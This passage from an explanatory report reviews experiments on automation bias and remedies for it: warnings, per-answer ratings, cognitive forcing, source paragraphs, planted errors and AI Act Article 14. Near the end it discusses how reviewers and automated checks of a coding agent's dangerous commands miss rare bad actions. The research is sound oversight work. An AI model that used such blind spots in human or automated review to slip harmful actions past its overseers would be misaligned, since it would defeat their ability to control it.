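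A camera inside the car had recorded where the operator was looking, so investigators didn't have to rely on the operator's memory. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. The company had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, which removed the person who might have noticed the operator's phone.

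Fatal crashes come to light even when no one is checking, unlike invented citations, which a reader has to notice. But crashes don't show how often operators looked at their phones on trips when nothing went wrong. Uber could have learned this from its camera recordings, but the Board found that managers rarely reviewed them.

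## Trials of ways to make people check

Uber could have warned its operators about complacency, watched the camera recordings, or put a second person back in each car. Researchers have tried similar remedies on people who use AI. A good remedy makes people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject more correct ones, but many studies don't report both effects.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

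Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments about an invented disease. Participants diagnosed it by judging whether a picture of a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, which all had the same proportion of dark to light cells.

The first experiment had 175 students. Those who read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the ten samples. Those who read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who read neither misclassified 29%. On the other 50 samples, all three groups made errors only 1% to 2% of the time, so the information didn't lead them to reject good advice.

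Vicente and Matute conclude that telling people about the risk of error is better than focusing only on accuracy. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance. The students who read neither figure made the most errors on the ten samples, even though they gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI was wrong (22%, when the true figure was 17%).

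The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible. Among 198 people online, those who saw the warning misclassified 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. In a repeat with 165 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that chance could explain. Another 78 people, who had no AI help, misclassified 4%.

Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. By this rough estimate, wrong advice raised the error rate by 28 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by 8 points.

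In the third experiment, participants then classified more samples without the AI. On the kind of sample the AI had got wrong, people who had seen the warning made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't. The difference between these two groups is the comparison that matters for judging the warning, and it wasn't significant. Vicente and Matute still see a protective effect, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, who made errors 6% of the time.

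Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising. This fits the checking inequality, because a general warning raises the apparent chance of error for every output, while a notice that an assistant often gets legal deadlines wrong would give the tenant a reason to check the lease.

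### Rating each answer

A cue can also apply to a single answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

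The trial didn't test the two cues separately. We guess the rating mattered more, because the benchmark figure didn't help people decide which advice was wrong.

The score also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But a gain of 25 points on wrong advice and a loss of 10 on right advice would produce almost the same average. In the second case, a hospital whose AI was right 90% of the time would do worse with the cues.

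The ratings came from three LLMs of different families, so they gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a nudge to check. Some doctors may have just deferred to three more AIs. That would still help if the models made different mistakes, but other models may detect planted errors more easily than the mistakes LLMs tend to share.

### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

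Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required participants to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. We calculated the middle row from the other two, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
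|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the follow rate on wrong suggestions from 64% to 48% and undid nearly half of the harm they caused. However, it also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. That loss could be due to chance. If it is real, and people behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, forcing improves results only when

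e × 19 > (1 − e) × 5

where e is the AI's error rate. This means e must be above about 21%. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. With a much better AI, the same forcing could do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought seemed to benefit more on the whole task, but people who don't enjoy it improved almost as much at picking the ingredient to remove.

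Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer output by having 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about how changing a step would alter the outcome, some answered both kinds and some answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining both kinds seemed to bring no benefit and may have done harm.

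Participants nevertheless thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful. A company that chose between the two kinds by asking its users would have picked the less effective one. Questions about assumptions may work because they give people something they can check. If the tenant had asked what assumptions were in the assistant's draft letter, one answer would have been the 30-day notice period.

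Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have people decide before they see the AI's output. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, first assessing the image without AI had no clear effect on the quality of diagnosis.

### Explanations and source passages

An explanation can make people accept more wrong answers if they take its presence as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says. It may only make the answer feel complete. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when there were noticeable inconsistencies or source citations, which make an answer easier to check.

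Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of help directly. They had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an LLM's explanation. We calculated the acceptance rates below from each group's overall acceptance and accuracy.

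| Help available | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| LLM's explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

Showing people the paragraphs instead of the whole article lowered their acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. The paragraphs saved time but apparently made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The LLM's explanation more than doubled acceptance of wrong answers.

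The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations, because participants had some reason to accept answers they thought a second system had checked. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed the same LLM that produced the answers to justify each one.

People who saw the explanation rejected hardly any right answers, fewer than people given any other option. If acceptance rates stayed the same, showing the explanation would lead to fewer mistakes than showing the whole article whenever the AI was wrong less than about 18% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanation would be better only when the AI was wrong less than about 4% of the time.

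Explanations can reduce overreliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with harder mazes. The format of an explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists did best when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to that format. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists more to compare with the scan than a list does.

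### Accountability and experience of failure

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students using an automated aid made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the checking inequality, accountability raises the worker's expected loss from a missed error. This could narrow the gap in the model by Huang and colleagues, in which the firm loses much more from a mistake than the worker does.

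But accountability can encourage deference, depending on what people get blamed for. The Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted risk-assessment tools found it professionally safer to use them because doing so protected them from blame. If an employer punishes staff only for mistakes they make when overruling the AI, they will learn not to overrule it.

One approach is to let people see an aid fail during training. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid fail during training, while others had only been told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the information needed to confirm its diagnoses, though still not all of it. The experiment was small, so it is better evidence about how much people check than about how often they accept wrong diagnoses.

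Feedback after each answer provides similar experience. When Shaw and Nave combined it with pay, people adopted fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones. Few other remedies have achieved both. Ordinary work rarely provides such prompt feedback, so an employer would have to create it.

### Remedies for tired reviewers

Planted errors are one way to create feedback. Some airport scanners superimpose an image of a weapon on a real bag and then display a message saying it was a test. Planting errors makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. It also provides an estimate of the share of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and finds 6 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 10 of them, and about 4 got through.

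Experimenters have planted many errors in AI output to measure how people check it, but we know of no trial that used them as a lasting way to improve checking. Some related evidence is encouraging. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. In Wolfe's visual search experiments, though, bursts of trials with common targets and feedback also led to more false alarms. Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure they are removed before the work is finished.

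In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break restored performance, which supports shorter sessions. We know of no comparable trial with people who check AI output. A break would do little to help a reviewer who misses errors because they are rare or hard to recognise.

Yan tested showing fewer prompts to people supervising an AI agent. Filtering out some of the harmless prompts saved effort without a clear loss of safety. However, bad actions were common even without the filter, so the experiment provides little evidence about a reviewer who sees one bad action in a thousand.

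The most striking result came from handing routine checks to software. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers mostly approved. If people still review every action the software allows, dangerous ones will be even rarer and probably easier to miss. Showing people only the doubtful actions may work better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the software passes 30 to a reviewer, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Then 30% of the actions the reviewer sees are dangerous, instead of 1%, and the reviewer can spend longer on each, but nobody reviews the tenth dangerous action.

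### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or lending. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to keep in mind that people may trust the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

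When a system identifies someone remotely, such as by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Having people check separately may matter, because the students in Skitka's study made about as many errors in pairs as alone.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and lending. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation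 also softened a separate duty on companies, which must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

The experiments suggest that knowing an AI can be wrong isn't enough to stop people from following its errors. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the people who had seen the warning said they noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. On average, those people put its error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. The warned group still did far worse than unaided people on the samples that the AI got wrong. NEJM Clinician reported that doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course also scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. These people knew that the AI could be wrong, but Article 14 concerns awareness of one's own tendency to over-rely on AI, which might have a different effect.

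*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases a reviewer must finish each day. Article 14 does let providers specify measures for that organisation to carry out. It also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so making them aware of the bias is only part of the duty.

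Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues more broadly that requiring human oversight gives false assurance. In his view, people can't do the checking that the rules expect of them, but their presence makes a flawed system seem acceptable and lets its makers and users avoid responsibility. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an agency adopts it because it expects officials to catch 90 of the errors. If they catch only 39%, as Dissanayake's programmers did with silent defects, 61 people get a wrong decision instead of 10.

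We think the criticism is right about untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight is worthless, because those officials would still correct 39 decisions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post critical of the Act, favours Green's alternative, in which institutions must justify and evaluate their use of an AI system and submit it to democratic review. Regulators could also seek evidence under Article 14 by having organisations plant errors and report how many their reviewers catch and how many correct outputs the reviewers wrongly reject.

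### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Vicente and Matute, two experiments with AI advice | Errors on wrong advice about 24% with the warning, 32% without; no clear loss on right advice | Very little |
| Benchmark accuracy plus a rating for each case | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians | Overall score up 7.6 points; effects on right and wrong advice unknown | Running three more models on each case |
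| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues, simulated AI | Wrong suggestions followed 48% of the time instead of 64%; accuracy on right ones perhaps 5 points lower | Extra time and effort; users dislike it |
| Source paragraphs instead of an LLM's explanation | Irons and colleagues, AI-extracted facts | Acceptance of wrong answers 19% instead of 60%; of right answers 84% instead of 98% | About 8 more seconds per answer |
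| Accountability | Skitka and colleagues, students with a simple aid | Fewer errors when people answer for accuracy or overall performance | Someone has to review the work; can encourage defensive deference |
| Failures during training | Bahner and colleagues, 24 people with a diagnostic aid | More checking, but still incomplete | Training time |
| Pay and feedback | Shaw and Nave, chatbot puzzles | Adoption of wrong answers 58% instead of 80%; of right answers 92% instead of 88% | Someone has to know the right answers |
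| Planted errors | Wolfe's visual searches; no trial as a lasting remedy for AI reviewers | More targets found, but more false alarms | Reviewers' time; planted errors could stay in the work |
| Shorter sessions | Mackworth's clock test; no trial with AI reviewers | A break restored detection | More reviewers or slower work |
| Fewer prompts | Yan, people supervising an agent | No clear change in the share of bad actions blocked | The filter may hide a bad action |
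| Automated check | Anthropic, coding agent | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands; testers blocked 13.6% | Nobody sees what the check wrongly allows |
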